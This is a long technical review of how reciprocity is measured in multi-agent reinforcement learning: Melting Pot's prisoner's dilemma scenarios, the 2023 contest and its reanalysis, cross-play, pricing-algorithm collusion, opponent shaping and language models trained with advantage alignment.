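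The agent's first defection would reveal which partner it has, but too late to be useful, because continued defection is the best reply both to a grim-trigger player that has started punishing and to a cooperator that never will. The agent therefore has to decide whether to start defecting based only on the mix of partners it expects. In a suite containing just scenarios 1 and 3, q is 1/2 and always defect wins with 304 points to 300.

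If tit-for-tat replaces grim trigger, the agent loses almost nothing by testing its partner. It can defect in the first encounter, cooperate in the second and watch whether the partner retaliates there. If the partner retaliates, the agent cooperates from then on and finishes with 149, one point less than it would get by always cooperating. If the partner keeps cooperating, the agent defects from the third encounter on and finishes with 248. The test raises the agent's expected return whenever more than about 1% of the partners are unconditional cooperators. How an ideal return-maximizer treats an unconditional cooperator therefore depends on how unforgiving it expects other partners to be.

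The agent gains less by defecting in Scenario 4, where one defection against a two-strikes bot raises its total from 150 to 152. If the partner turns out to have only one strike, the agent gets 5 for the defection, 0 when it returns to cooperation and 1 in each of the remaining 48 encounters, a total of 53. To gain on average, the agent would have to be about 98% sure that its partner is a two-strikes bot. Agapiou and colleagues also recommend that agents simply cooperate, though they don't give this arithmetic.

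These calculations assume that the agent cannot time a defection for the last encounter. In the first version of Melting Pot it could, because every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Leibo and colleagues noted that the best plan against grim-trigger bots was probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect. In version 2.0, episodes end at random after step 1,000. Just before a possible ending, the episode has a 90% chance of continuing, and if it continues, it lasts another 1,000 steps on average. At about 40 steps per encounter, an agent that defects against a grim-trigger bot at that point gains 2 points but loses an expected 45.

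### High returns without reciprocity

In scenario 1, an agent that always defects earns 250 and one that plays tit-for-tat earns 150. If the random agent earns nothing, a perfect reciprocator gets a rescaled score of 0.6, and only a fully exploitative agent gets 1. Baker's defection difference would rank the reciprocator higher. Leibo and colleagues explicitly say that a rational visitor's objective is to exploit unconditional cooperators. Agapiou and colleagues agree that constant defection is the optimal reply, but they point out that the agent doesn't know its partner's strategy and could set off a grim trigger by defecting.

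Tit-for-tat also earns less than always defect in scenarios 0, 2 and 7. The difference in scenario 2 is one point, which tit-for-tat loses by cooperating in the first round. In scenario 0, where the partner is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, the expected totals are 99.5 for tit-for-tat and 150 for always defect. An agent that did well in these four scenarios and badly in the rest may have learned only to defect.

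An unconditional cooperator does as well as a reciprocator against the reciprocating bots in scenarios 3, 4 and 5, so high returns there do not prove reciprocity. In other games, steady cooperation may not be the best reply to a reciprocator. Melting Pot's version of Chicken gives each player 3 when both choose the peaceful move, "dove". A player that chooses the aggressive move, "hawk", against a dove gets 5 and leaves its partner 2, and two hawks get nothing. An agent that alternates hawk and dove against a tit-for-tat bot averages 3.5, compared with 3 for steady dove play. Agapiou and colleagues describe alternation as the successful strategy in this game.

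Agents can also exploit a bot's reciprocity. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a group of agents in the river-cleaning game playing with a bot that cleans if one of them starts to. The agents got the bot to start cleaning, then switched to eating apples.

### The eight-player scenarios

The eight-player prisoner's dilemma has six scenarios. Encounters are still between two players, but each player can choose whom to approach. After an encounter, both players leave the game for 50 steps instead of five.

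| Scenario | Focal players | Background players | What it asks of the focal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 cooperators | Cooperate, or exploit the bots for a higher return |
| 1 | 7 | 1 cooperator | Cooperate with one another |
| 2 | 6 | 2 defectors | Cooperate with one another and defect against the bots |
| 3 | 1 | 7 one-strike grim triggers | Never defect first |
| 4 | 1 | 7 two-strikes grim triggers | Cooperate, with some room for error |
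| 5 | 3 | 5 grim triggers with one to three strikes | Cooperate with one another and with the bots |

The resident scenarios, 1 and 2, mostly measure how the focal players treat one another. If players met at random, six out of every seven of a focal player's encounters would be with another focal player in scenario 1, and five out of seven in scenario 2. In scenario 2, focal players that always cooperated would then average 2.14 points an encounter. If they cooperated with one another and defected only against the two defecting bots, they would average 2.43 once they had identified the bots. Always cooperating with defectors would therefore lower the return by only 12%, whereas defecting against everyone would lower the average to 1.

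A focal player has to tell individuals apart to treat bots and fellow agents differently. Leibo and colleagues gave each player in their version of this game its own colour, which changed between episodes but not within them. An agent could therefore remember who had defected, but it couldn't learn in training that a particular colour was untrustworthy. An agent can also protect itself by avoiding known defectors. It may then never defect against them, so a measure based only on its moves would miss its response.

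Once triggered, a k-strikes bot punishes everyone it meets, even players that have done nothing to it. Leibo and colleagues report that this starts a wave of recriminations in which all the bots are soon defecting. Suppose a visitor and seven one-strike bots pair off in rounds, and the visitor defects once against one of the bots. That bot can trigger another in the next round, those two can trigger two more, and those four can trigger the remaining three. All seven bots can therefore be defecting as early as three rounds after the visitor's defection.

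This heavily penalizes a visitor for defecting, but it weakens the link between an agent's conduct and the response it gets. A bot may defect against an agent because of something a third player did. In scenario 5, one focal player's defection can lower the returns of the other two, and the score averages all three. An agent that retaliates against a triggered bot may be a sound reciprocator even though its own side started the conflict.

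The wave can also start without a defection, if a bot misjudges a cooperative partner. If seven one-strike bots each have one encounter per round and a 2% chance of misjudging their partner in each encounter, there is a 76% chance that at least one bot does so within ten rounds.

### What the bots earn

Melting Pot uses focal return as its main score because it is easy to interpret and applies to every game in the collection. Some alternatives do not apply to every game. The total reward of all players, for instance, is always zero in a purely competitive game. For judging whether agents are suitable for practical use, Leibo et al. and Agapiou et al. propose secondary measures, including the background players' average return. They suggest that the agents' effect on background players may indicate how the agents would affect people.

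This measure detects the exploitation that focal return rewards. In scenario 1, an agent that switches from cooperation to constant defection raises its own total from 150 to 250 and reduces the bot's from 150 to 0. The measure is less useful for identifying reciprocity, as the bots' totals in the four idealized pairings show.

| Agent | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Grim trigger earns | Tit-for-tat earns | Total |
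|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 250 | 150 | 150 | 700 |
| Always defect | 0 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 148 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 54 | 150 | 150 | 504 |

The bots earn most from the unconditional cooperator, largely because the defector can exploit it. Ranking agents by background return would therefore favour naive cooperation, and ranking them by focal return can favour exploitation.

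Leibo and colleagues also measured how equally the bots' earnings were distributed. Their index is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, and equals 1 when every bot earns the same positive amount. With only one bot, the index is 1 if that bot earns anything, so it adds nothing in the two-player scenarios. In larger groups it can show that some bots did well at the expense of others, but it could also be high because a population of defectors left all the bots equally badly off.

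Despite these proposals, the 2023 Melting Pot contest ranked its entrants by focal return. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) concluded afterwards that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the entries and found that the top ones were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities.

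The bots' returns are much more informative when compared between two scenarios. In the table above, a bot that cooperates with the tit-for-tat agent earns 96 more points than one that defects against it. A cooperating bot earns 100 fewer points than a defecting one when the partner always cooperates, and 50 fewer when the partner always defects. The cooperating bot's return minus the defecting bot's is Lerer and Peysakhovich's IncentC, which can be calculated from the returns in scenarios 1 and 2.

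## Melting Pot results, the 2023 contest and its reanalysis

Most published Melting Pot results are focal returns averaged over scenarios that reward different behaviour. To learn about reciprocity from these averages, one has to work out which simple policies would have earned the same score and, where possible, look at the agents' rules.

### The 2022 baselines

Agapiou and colleagues trained agents with three methods. Two of them, ACB (actor-critic baseline) and V-MPO, are general-purpose reinforcement learning methods. The third, OPRE, is designed for multiplayer games, and part of its network receives the other players' observations during training. Agapiou and colleagues also trained reward-sharing variants, which maximize the average reward of all players instead of their own.

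Each agent trained for a billion steps, in three separate runs per substrate. In Coins and the two-player prisoner's dilemma, five agents trained together in changing pairs, so no agent could adapt to just one partner. But all five learned at the same time, and nothing guaranteed that any would play like a grim-trigger bot.

Averaged over all substrates, ACB scored highest, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues had ranked V-MPO first, then OPRE, then ACB. Agapiou and colleagues attribute the change mainly to PopArt, a network layer that puts rewards of very different sizes on a common scale. V-MPO already had this layer in 2021, but ACB did not. If that explanation is right, the change in ranking has little to do with how agents behave toward unfamiliar partners.

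Reward sharing lowered the average score, perhaps because it makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions earned a reward. But the reward-sharing agents did best in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. They were also the only agents that did significantly better than random in Clean Up. In Coins, rescaling had made every agent look successful, but the researchers watched the agents play and saw that they were not cooperating.

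For each substrate, Agapiou and colleagues plot the return in training beside the return in every test scenario. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the two is a misleading measure of generalization. The next table shows why, using 50 encounters and the four idealized partners from the previous section (a cooperator, a defector, a one-strike grim trigger and a tit-for-tat player).

| Policy | Return with a copy of itself | Mean return with the four partners | Gap |
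|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| Always defect | 50 | 102 | −52 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 124.75 | 25.25 |

The constant defector appears to generalize best because its training partners were more hostile than the test partners. Tracking the return in each scenario during training is more informative. For instance, if the return with a constant cooperator rises towards 250 while the return with a grim-trigger bot falls towards 54, the agents are learning to defect.

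### Why reward sharing can help without reciprocity

Reward sharing can produce unconditional cooperation, as it did for the Q-learners in *Kant-Q*. In the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, such cooperation would be enough for a high score. The table shows a focal player's average payoff per encounter if players meet at random, ignoring the few encounters before the grim-trigger bots start to retaliate.

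| Scenario | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0: one focal player, seven cooperators | 3 | 5 |
| 1: seven focal players, one cooperator | 3 | 1.57 |
| 2: six focal players, two defectors | 2.14 | 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5: grim-trigger bots | 3 | 1 |
| Mean over all six scenarios | 2.86 | 1.76 |

Unconditional cooperation has no such advantage in the ten two-player scenarios. Under the assumptions used earlier, a constant cooperator would total 897 points and a constant defector at least 920. Unconditional cooperation could therefore explain a lead over defecting agents in the eight-player game, but not in the two-player game. Agapiou and colleagues mention the prisoner's dilemma in their summary but don't distinguish the two versions.

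An unconditional cooperator earns nothing in scenarios 2 and 8, where the bot defects from the start, so reward-sharing agents that did well in both would have learned more than unconditional cooperation.

### The 2023 contest

More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the 2023 Melting Pot contest. Trivedi and colleagues ran it on four substrates: the eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries of each colour ripen faster when that colour covers more of the field, so players gain by settling on one colour, but they prefer different ones. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls and can break into one another's rooms and eliminate their occupants.

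| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

A score of 1 equalled the best baseline from 2022. In the final phase, the confidence intervals of the leading teams barely overlapped, so luck within the test episodes does not explain their order. Tešić and colleagues later analysed 26 entries, whose scores averaged about 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 between entries.

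The 51 final scenarios were not all new to the teams. Twelve were the practice scenarios, and teams could adjust their agents for ten days after seeing their practice scores. The other 39 resembled the public scenarios more closely than Trivedi and colleagues had expected. Each team could also enter up to three submissions and keep the best result. The winning team prepared two policies for Allelopathic Harvest, one preferring red berries and one preferring green.

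The scoring rule averaged over substrates without capping the scores, which rewarded specialists. For example, an entry scoring 3.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on the four substrates would average 1.25 and beat an entry that scored 1.1 on each. The top two teams excelled on a few substrates and did very badly on others. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking teams on each substrate separately would have prevented this.

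Teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, and the problem was worst among hand-coded entries. In one Territory: Rooms episode, two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory. They cooperated with each other, but their focal return did not measure how they would treat a cooperative stranger. The organizers had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the distinction between focal and background players, and they had not planned for hand-coded agents.

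### How five teams played the prisoner's dilemma

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the methods of five leading teams, including the winner, Marlshmallows. For the prisoner's dilemma, they used the following rules and rewards.

| Team | Method | Rule or training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-coded | Prefer red resources. After collecting two of either colour, interact with the nearest player. |
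| rookie | Network combined with hand-written rules | Each agent is either a cooperator or a defector for as long as it stays in the game. Defectors never start an interaction. |
| Tess-v1 | Trained | +1 for collecting green, −1 for collecting red, +30 for a cooperative interaction |
| monkey_king | Hand-coded | Seek cooperation. After five defections by others, collect red from then on. |
| MeltingTeam | Trained | 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for every other outcome |

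Only monkey_king's rule makes cooperation depend on what other players have done. It is a grim trigger with a threshold of five defections, but as described it counts defections by all players together. If six of these agents share a game with two constant defectors and players meet at random, two in seven of an agent's encounters are with a defector, so it reaches the threshold after 17 or 18 encounters on average. It then defects against everyone, including its five teammates, who count those defections toward their own thresholds.

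Under MeltingTeam's reward, an agent gains nothing by retaliating, since every reply to a defector earns zero. The team thought the ideal agent would cooperate with its own population and defect against the bots, but telling them apart from images was too difficult. It chose pure cooperation because that generally gave a higher focal return than pure defection. It also penalized agents for taking more than one resource, to leave enough for the others. Team rookie wanted a similar distinction between its own agents and the bots, and thought the presence of k-strikes bots encouraged defection.

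The winner's agents ignored their partners' past behaviour. Counting its starting resources, an agent that collects two red resources has a cooperate share of 1/4, which a reciprocating bot with a threshold of one half would count as a defection. Two agents that each collect two red resources earn 1.69 each when they meet, compared with 2.69 each if both had collected two green ones. Trivedi and colleagues rated eight entries on several abilities, and the winner had the lowest rating for the prisoner's dilemma.

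In Clean Up, the winner's rule was close to the opposite of reciprocity. Two agents started as cleaners. One switched to eating apples if it had seen at least two other players in the water during the past 20 steps, and the other did so if it had seen at least three. Both therefore cleaned less when others seemed to be cleaning more. This can divide the work efficiently, but it also lets the agents eat apples while cooperative bots do the cleaning.

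Several entries recognized their teammates by a prearranged signal, much like the handshake strategies in Axelrod-style tournaments. The winner's agents in Territory: Rooms opened with a fixed series of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour that did something else as a background player. In Clean Up, monkey_king's agents lined up at a meeting point by step 30, counted how many of them there were and assigned roles.

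### A model of the entries' abilities

Tešić and colleagues tried to separate the abilities behind the contest scores. They used the contest organizers' labels, which marked whether each held-out scenario involved each of 16 "demands", such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Some demands were duplicates, such as partner choice, time pressure and ostracism, which appeared in exactly the same scenarios. The team removed the duplicates and any demand that was not associated with lower scores, which left seven: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching, convention following, time pressure, prosocial newcomers and visitor mode.

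Their method, called a measurement layout, is a Bayesian model. It starts with a broad range of possible abilities for each entry and narrows the range by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. It works as follows:

1. For each demand j, the entry has an ability θⱼ between 0 and 1. It also has a single "base chance" ρ, which applies wherever a demand is absent.
2. For a given scenario, each of the seven demands contributes a factor λⱼ, equal to θⱼ if the demand is present and ρ if it is absent.
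3. The predicted score Λ is the product of all seven factors, so a strong ability cannot fully make up for a weak one.
4. The actual scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1 and averaged over blocks of five episodes, vary randomly around Λ. The model also estimates how widely they vary.

An entry that scores much lower whenever reciprocity is present therefore gets a low reciprocity estimate. The next table applies the formula to the mean estimates for one entry from the winning team, Team 1, and one from Team 4.

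| | Team 1 entry | Team 4 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity ability | 0.416 | 0.834 |
| Visitor ability | 0.974 | 0.518 |
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.806 |
| Predicted score with no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Predicted score with reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Predicted score with reciprocity and visitor mode | 0.17 | 0.15 |

When a scenario requires reciprocity, the Team 1 entry's predicted score halves, while the other entry's barely changes. If the scenario also puts the agents in visitor mode, the Team 1 entry is slightly ahead again. Its high visitor ability partly compensates for its weakness in reciprocity, so a good score in a scenario labelled as requiring reciprocity doesn't imply a high reciprocity estimate.

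All three Team 1 entries had reciprocity estimates between 0.41 and 0.42. Team 2's ranged from 0.50 to 0.55, and two of Team 4's were above 0.8. Several lower-scoring entries also had higher estimates than Team 1's. Forgiveness estimates were around 0.8 for Team 1 and around 0.7 for many others, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, so the analysis gives little evidence about which agents would resume cooperation after a conflict.

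The leading entries did stand out in their base chance, which was 0.82 to 0.85 for Teams 1 and 2, and 0.76 to 0.78 for Teams 9, 10 and 12. Because the model multiplies the base chance by itself for every absent demand, a base chance of 0.84 gives a predicted score twice as high as one of 0.76 when no demands are present. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. They think this may apply to more than the hand-coded winner, since several trained entries also had a high base chance.

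### How far the estimates can be trusted

The finding about base chance partly results from how the model is built. When most demands are absent from most scenarios, the base chance determines most of the predicted score, so an entry with a high average will tend to get a high base chance whatever the reason for its success. The winner's published rules are more direct evidence, because they show that its agents took red resources regardless of what their partners had done.

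"Reciprocity ability" in this analysis means success in scenarios that the contest organizers labelled as requiring reciprocity. The model uses only focal returns, which don't show whether an agent changed its behaviour in response to a partner. An agent that always cooperates gets a full score against a grim-trigger bot, so its reciprocity estimate will be high if many of the labelled scenarios contain such bots. The labels are also hand-made and yes-or-no, so a scenario that needs a little reciprocity counts the same as one that depends on it entirely.

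The estimates may also reflect skill at particular games. Tešić and colleagues did not include the substrate in their model, and they acknowledge that it could affect which abilities an agent shows. If the organizers applied the reciprocity label mainly to one or two substrates, an agent that was bad at finding resources there would appear bad at reciprocating. In an earlier analysis, Trivedi and colleagues treated the four substrates as separate demands. They found low prisoner's dilemma ability in all eight entries studied, but did not include reciprocity as a demand.

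An entry tested for 80 episodes has 16 blocks in each of 51 scenarios, or 816 data points, but the demands vary only between scenarios. More episodes make each scenario's score more precise but add no new combinations of demands. The narrow range around the Team 1 entry's reciprocity estimate, 0.379 to 0.452, therefore probably understates the uncertainty about how the entry would do in new scenarios.

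Tešić and colleagues used 653 of the 816 blocks to fit the model and the other 163 to test its predictions. Because 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have contributed blocks to both sets. A random split would divide nearly all the scenarios this way, so the test would mostly measure how well the model predicts further episodes of scenarios used to fit it. Even so, its predictions were poor for several entries, and the researchers interpreted only the profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. They also note that some demands occur in only a few scenarios and that their results may not carry over to other test suites.

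### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

Many of the same organizers ran a successor contest in 2024 for agents built on large language models. The agents interacted through natural language in a simulation environment called Concordia. The contest's sponsors provided $33,000 in computing support, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest tested whether agents could find opportunities for mutual gain with a range of partners, in scenarios from negotiation to collective action problems.

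Smith and colleagues found that the agents fell far short of what reliable cooperation requires, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. An agent can enforce a norm by withdrawing cooperation from a defector, but also by complaining or rallying other players, so an agent that reciprocates well may still score low because it persuades poorly. The language models of 2024 are also far behind current ones, although the newer models that Han and colleagues tested in self-play showed more persistence than reciprocity.

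### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers that use Melting Pot test different things. *Bidirectional Distillation* (2025) follows the standard protocol and compares training methods by their rescaled focal returns on five tasks, including social dilemmas. Such results measure how agents perform with strangers, but as in the contest, agents can score well by exploiting others.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six substrates, including the prisoner's dilemma, and trains on five and tests on the sixth. The tested agent therefore faces an unfamiliar game, whereas in the standard protocol only the partners are new. If it fails to retaliate against a defector, this may be because it hasn't worked out which resource stands for defection.

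*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) trains a single policy to act out different personas and reports results from three training substrates, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that substrate, a classifier identified which of ten personas had produced a stretch of play with 62.5% accuracy, averaged over three runs, against 10% by chance. The personas therefore behave differently, but the accuracy would be just as high if they differed only in how they moved around the map. Scores with held-out partners would be needed to tell whether any persona reciprocates.

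## Play against independently trained partners

In cross-play, researchers run the same training method several times with different seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), stop the training and pair agents from different runs. Nobody has to write rules for the partners, as people did for Melting Pot's bots. Because each partner learned the same game in the same way as the agent under test, a breakdown in cooperation probably means that the agents had come to rely on the habits of their own training partners.

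### The joint-policy correlation matrix

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned cross-play into a measure they call joint-policy correlation. For a two-player game it works as follows:

1. Train several runs that differ only in their seed. Each run produces one policy for player 1 and one for player 2.
2. Pair every player 1 with every player 2, and enter the two players' combined average return in a table.
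3. Average the entries on the diagonal, where both players come from the same run, to get D̄. Average all the other entries to get Ō.
4. Calculate the average proportional loss, R₋ = (D̄ − Ō)/D̄.

Suppose three runs of the prisoner's dilemma each produce a different pair of players. Both players play tit-for-tat in run A and grim trigger in run B. In run C, both play win-stay lose-shift but open with a defection. The table gives the two players' combined payoff per round over ten rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

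| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run A** | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| **Player 1 from run B** | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| **Player 1 from run C** | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

The diagonal entries average 5.87 and the others 4.53, so the loss is 1.33/5.87, or 0.23. Run C causes all of it. Its two players both defect in round 1 and cooperate afterwards, which works well as long as both open the same way. When one of them meets a tit-for-tat player, the two repeat a three-round cycle in which each exploits the other once and both defect once.

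Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents lost in small grid worlds when paired with partners from different training runs. In Laser Tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam, agents that had trained together earned a combined 30.44 on one map, while agents from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34%. On a larger map the loss was 72%. In a game where players only collected apples, it was 0.3%, presumably because the agents had nothing to coordinate. Training each new policy against a mixture of others instead of a single partner cut the two Laser Tag losses to 5.5% and 15%.

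A small loss is weak evidence of reciprocity. The loss would be zero if the agents from all three runs always defected, or if none of them ever defected first, whether or not they would retaliate.

The loss can be negative. If one run produces unconditional cooperators and another produces unconditional defectors, the diagonal entries are 6 and 2 and the off-diagonal entries are both 5, so the loss is −0.25. The cooperator earns nothing in every mixed pair, even though the negative loss makes cross-play look like an improvement. For games with more players or unequal roles, Lanctot and colleagues calculate a separate loss for each player's position. That doesn't help here, because the defector plays each position in one mixed pair and the cooperator plays it in the other. A tester has to look at both players' payoffs in each cell.

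The loss also depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves the players' incentives unchanged but lowers the loss in the worked example from 0.23 to 0.17. Comparing losses between games is therefore risky unless the scales assign zero to the same outcome, such as mutual defection.

### Pricing algorithms that collude only with a familiar rival

Cross-play matters to economists because real firms would probably train their pricing algorithms in private and then compete against unfamiliar ones. Two sellers that both charge high prices are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because each could gain by undercutting the other. Experiments had shown that pairs of Q-learners can learn to keep prices high, but the experimenters had tested each learner against the rival it trained with.

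Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners that chose from 20 prices and remembered both sellers' prices in the previous period. Training took more than two million periods on average. They scored the results with a collusion index:

M = (average profit − profit in one-shot equilibrium) / (maximum joint profit − profit in one-shot equilibrium)

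The index is 0 when the sellers compete as they would in a single period and 1 when together they earn as much as a monopolist would. Across eight levels of production cost, pairs that had trained together scored between 0.70 and 0.87. The agents also appeared to reciprocate. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price, its rival punished it, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

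Eschenbaum and colleagues then froze the policies and paired sellers from runs that differed only in their seed. Collusion disappeared, and average profits fell to about the one-shot equilibrium level. Longer play with the same policies did not restore collusion. When the agents resumed learning, they returned to a fairly high level of collusion, but again only after a very long time.

In another test, the new rival also had a different production cost from the training rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues applied Lanctot's formula to the collusion index and found an average loss of 0.72. Much of the remaining profit went to whichever seller had the lower cost, so even the index of about 0.2 that remained was not evidence of balanced cooperation.

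The policies failed because training had determined only a small part of each one. With 20 prices and two sellers, a policy must specify a reply to 400 possible situations, but a pair that has settled on one price each visits only one of them. In two runs that had reached the same high price, the sellers punished the same forced price cut in different ways. Some pairs returned to the high price from any starting point, but others could get stuck elsewhere. When Eschenbaum and colleagues combined one seller from each of two such runs, the new pair could settle at several points, none of which was the original high price.

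This weakens the evidence from punishment in self-play. A seller can punish its training partner and then return to high prices without having a general rule that an independently trained partner could recognize, because both the punishment and the return depend on the two sellers' policies.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices survived cross-play when each agent could see only its own last price. Wherever these agents learned to charge high prices in training, mostly at higher production costs, they did about as well with a new rival. But once frozen, such an agent follows the same sequence of prices whatever its rival charges, so it cannot reciprocate by punishing a price cut or rewarding restraint. The simpler policies transferred better here because they ignored the rival's prices.

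The size of the threat from self-learning pricing algorithms is still disputed, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

### Agents that account for their partner's learning

Opponent-shaping methods train an agent to improve the return it will get after its partner has learned from their encounters. LOLA (Foerster et al.) maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where V₁ is the agent's expected return, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, and Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. This objective includes the return the agent would lose later if exploiting the partner now taught it to defect. Later methods differ mainly in how they represent the partner's response. POLA limits how much the agent's behaviour can change per update, LOQA models the response using the partner's estimates of each action's value, and best response shaping trains against a partner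 that has learned the best reply. Advantage alignment adjusts how strongly each action is reinforced.

Foerster and colleagues paired LOLA agents with other learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. The table shows average discounted returns per round.

| First learner | Second learner | First learner's return | Second learner's return |
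|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Independent | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |
| Independent | Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.46 |

A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner is using LOLA. It gained nothing from this assumption against an ordinary LOLA agent, and both agents did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other.

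The pairing of LOLA with an independent learner is the most informative about exploitation. Both players did much better than two independent learners, but the LOLA agent earned 0.26 more than its partner. Since an exploiter earns 3 more than its victim, the share of rounds in which the LOLA agent exploited its partner was about 9 percentage points higher than the share in which its partner exploited it, after discounting.

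Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament with four older learning algorithms, including a simple Q-learner and one that learns faster when it is losing. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma.

Both players kept learning throughout these experiments, so the results compare learning methods, not finished policies. None of the partners was a fixed bot or held out in the sense used here. A LOLA agent may do well by steering its partner's learning, which it couldn't do against tit-for-tat or always defect, because they never learn. The main experiments also gave each LOLA agent access to its partner's parameters. In Coins, about 80% of the coins picked up by agents with this access were their own colour, compared with about 60% for agents that had to infer the parameters from their partner's behaviour. Collecting coins indiscriminately would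 give 50%.

LOLA's success also depends on how the policy is represented. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which introduced POLA, reports that well-tuned LOLA always found tit-for-tat when the policy was a table of probabilities, but failed with a neural network once the gains from cooperation became small enough. According to *LOQA*, another weakness is that LOLA treats its partner as an ordinary learner even when the partner also uses LOLA.

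### Language models trained with advantage alignment

Fixed and separately trained partners feature in a more recent test. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train language models in three games. Ordinary reinforcement learning led models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play greedily in all three. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model with advantage alignment, which gives the agent's action in round t the credit

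A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

Here A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the partner's advantages, or how much better than average their returns were. The discount factor γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. For example, suppose β and γ equal 1 and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1 for the partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the credit is −1 + 2 = 1 and training reinforces the action. If they add up to −2, the credit is −1 − 2 = −3 and training discourages it.

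The agent therefore earns credit for helping its partner after things have gone well and for hurting it after they have gone badly. The formula is derived from the agent's interest in its own return, but it nearly writes reciprocity into the learning rule. Setting β to 0 brought back mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Calculating this credit requires the partner's rewards during training, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player would.

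In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues called the two moves A and B so that the model could not simply recall the game from its training text. The trained agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with an always-cooperate bot. Against an always-defect bot, they lost the first round and then defected. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would do the same. The evidence that the agents forgive comes from sample games. In one, an agent retaliated against a defection and resumed cooperating after its partner did.

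The other two games require more than a choice between two moves:

- In Split No-Comm, two players repeatedly divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. A cooperative player leaves an item to whoever values it more, while a defector always claims everything.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins at 10 each, compared with 1 for the other. The players exchange messages before making their claims, so they can lie about their hands.

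Bots for Trust-and-Split would be hard to write by hand because partners have to converse. Piche and colleagues instead trained defectors with ordinary reinforcement learning, and cooperators by rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. One can calculate Lerer and Peysakhovich's three scores from the average payoffs per round.

| Game | Agent | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
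| Split No-Comm | Advantage alignment | 109.8 | −0.5 | 16.2 |
| | Cooperator | about 128 | −14.2 | about −14 |
| | Defector | 82.5 | 0 | −14.2 |
| Trust-and-Split | Advantage alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |
| | Cooperator | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| | Defector | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |

The advantage-alignment agents are the only ones with a positive IncentC in either game, meaning that only their partners earned more by cooperating than by defecting. They also scored almost as well against defectors as another defector would. The averages cover eight runs, including a minority in which the agents ended up playing greedily.

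The agents did not share equally with cooperators. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134.0 against an unconditional cooperator, which earned 102.7. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 44.9 and their cooperative partners earned 37.1. Two cooperators playing each other in that game earned 49.9 each, so the unequal division left both sides worse off than full cooperation would have.

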